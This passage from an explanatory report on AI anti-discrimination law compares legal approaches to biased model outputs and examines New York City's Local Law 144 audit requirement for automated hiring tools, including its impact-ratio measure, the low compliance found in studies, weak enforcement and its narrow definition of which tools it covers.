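| A developer trains a hiring model to favour women | Unlawful if an employer uses it to choose staff | Probably a breach |
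| An image generator changes the race of historical figures | Usually not covered, because it decides nothing about anyone | A breach |
| A summary leaves out a woman's diagnosis | Covered only if it contributes to worse treatment, which is hard to prove | Possibly a breach of the truthfulness principle |

The two approaches agree on the second example, which matters because many recent models slightly favour women or Black applicants. They disagree most about the first. In another order, from December 2025, Trump argued that Colorado's 2024 act might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The concern would be reasonable if a law required equal outcomes whatever the facts, as the example of BMI advice showed. But Colorado's act required reasonable care, and disparate impact law lets an employer keep a criterion that the job needs. An employer can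 comply without falsifying anyone's score, though it may have to stop giving points for unbroken employment.

### New York City's audit law

Nearly all of these laws let someone else choose the testing method, so a weak test may be enough to comply. Zollo and colleagues argue that researchers must develop better methods before lawmakers can write effective rules. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, does specify a measure, so it provides a partial test of that argument.

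The law bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Mills puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, the same ratio that the four-fifths rule uses, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. If 53% of men and 47% of women score above it, the ratio for women is 47 / 53, or 0.89.

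That figure can be misleading if the employer interviews only the highest scorers. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, their scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the employer interviews the top 5%. About 5.8% of the men and 4.2% of the women would get interviews. The ratio of those rates is 0.73, which is below four-fifths even though the published ratio would be well above it.

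The audit also does not cover age or disability, the grounds of two of Mobley's main claims. An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so a good overall ratio can hide a poor one at a particular employer, as in the pymetrics data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with Local Law 144, although anyone who sues under another law can use that ratio as evidence.

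#### How many employers published an audit

Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) tested compliance in *Null Compliance* by having 155 student investigators look up 391 employers and record what a job applicant would find. Only 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit, and 13 (3.3%) had posted a notice telling candidates about a tool. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

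These figures do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not use automated tools, and others may have decided that the law does not cover the tools they use. An outsider cannot tell these employers apart from those ignoring their duty, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". The high published ratios might mean that the tools are fair, or that employers with poor results found a reason not to publish.

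The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to find violations, but it has relied mainly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported in an audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, that the department had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in about two years. The auditors also made test calls about such tools to the city's information line, and three-quarters never reached the department.

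The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The auditors faced some of the same uncertainty about coverage as the students, so some of these may not be actual violations. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the department was not looking closely.

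#### Who decides whether the rule applies

The main weakness is the definition of a covered tool. The law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces a person's judgement. The department's rules interpret this narrowly, to mean that the employer does one of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement.

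An employer that gives equal weight to the tool's score, the applicant's experience and a recruiter's opinion therefore needs no audit, but one that gives the score 40% and the other two 30% each does need one. Applicants cannot see those weights, and many employers have probably never set any. The formal weight may also not reflect the tool's actual influence, since participants in Wilson and colleagues' study mostly followed biased recommendations that they were free to ignore.

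*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, reached a similar conclusion about the law's definitions. The law does not clearly define which tools it covers or who counts as an independent auditor, so auditors, vendors and employers have had to decide among themselves. The researchers conclude that the result does not protect applicants.

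New York's experience therefore only partly supports the case for specific rules. The measure is precise enough that anyone with the data can repeat the calculation, and the 18 published audits give applicants information they would not otherwise have. But employers decide whether the law applies to them, and they can do so without telling anyone. None of this research measured whether the law made hiring less discriminatory, which would require comparing outcomes before and after the law took effect, or between employers that did and didn't have to comply.

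A clearer rule on coverage would be fairly easy to write. The city could require every employer that uses software to score, rank or recommend candidates to publish either an audit or a signed statement explaining why it doesn't need one. An inspector could then check the statements, and an employer with neither document would clearly be in breach. The EU's AI Act similarly requires a provider that decides its hiring tool is not high-risk to document its reasons before selling the tool, and a regulator can ask to see them.
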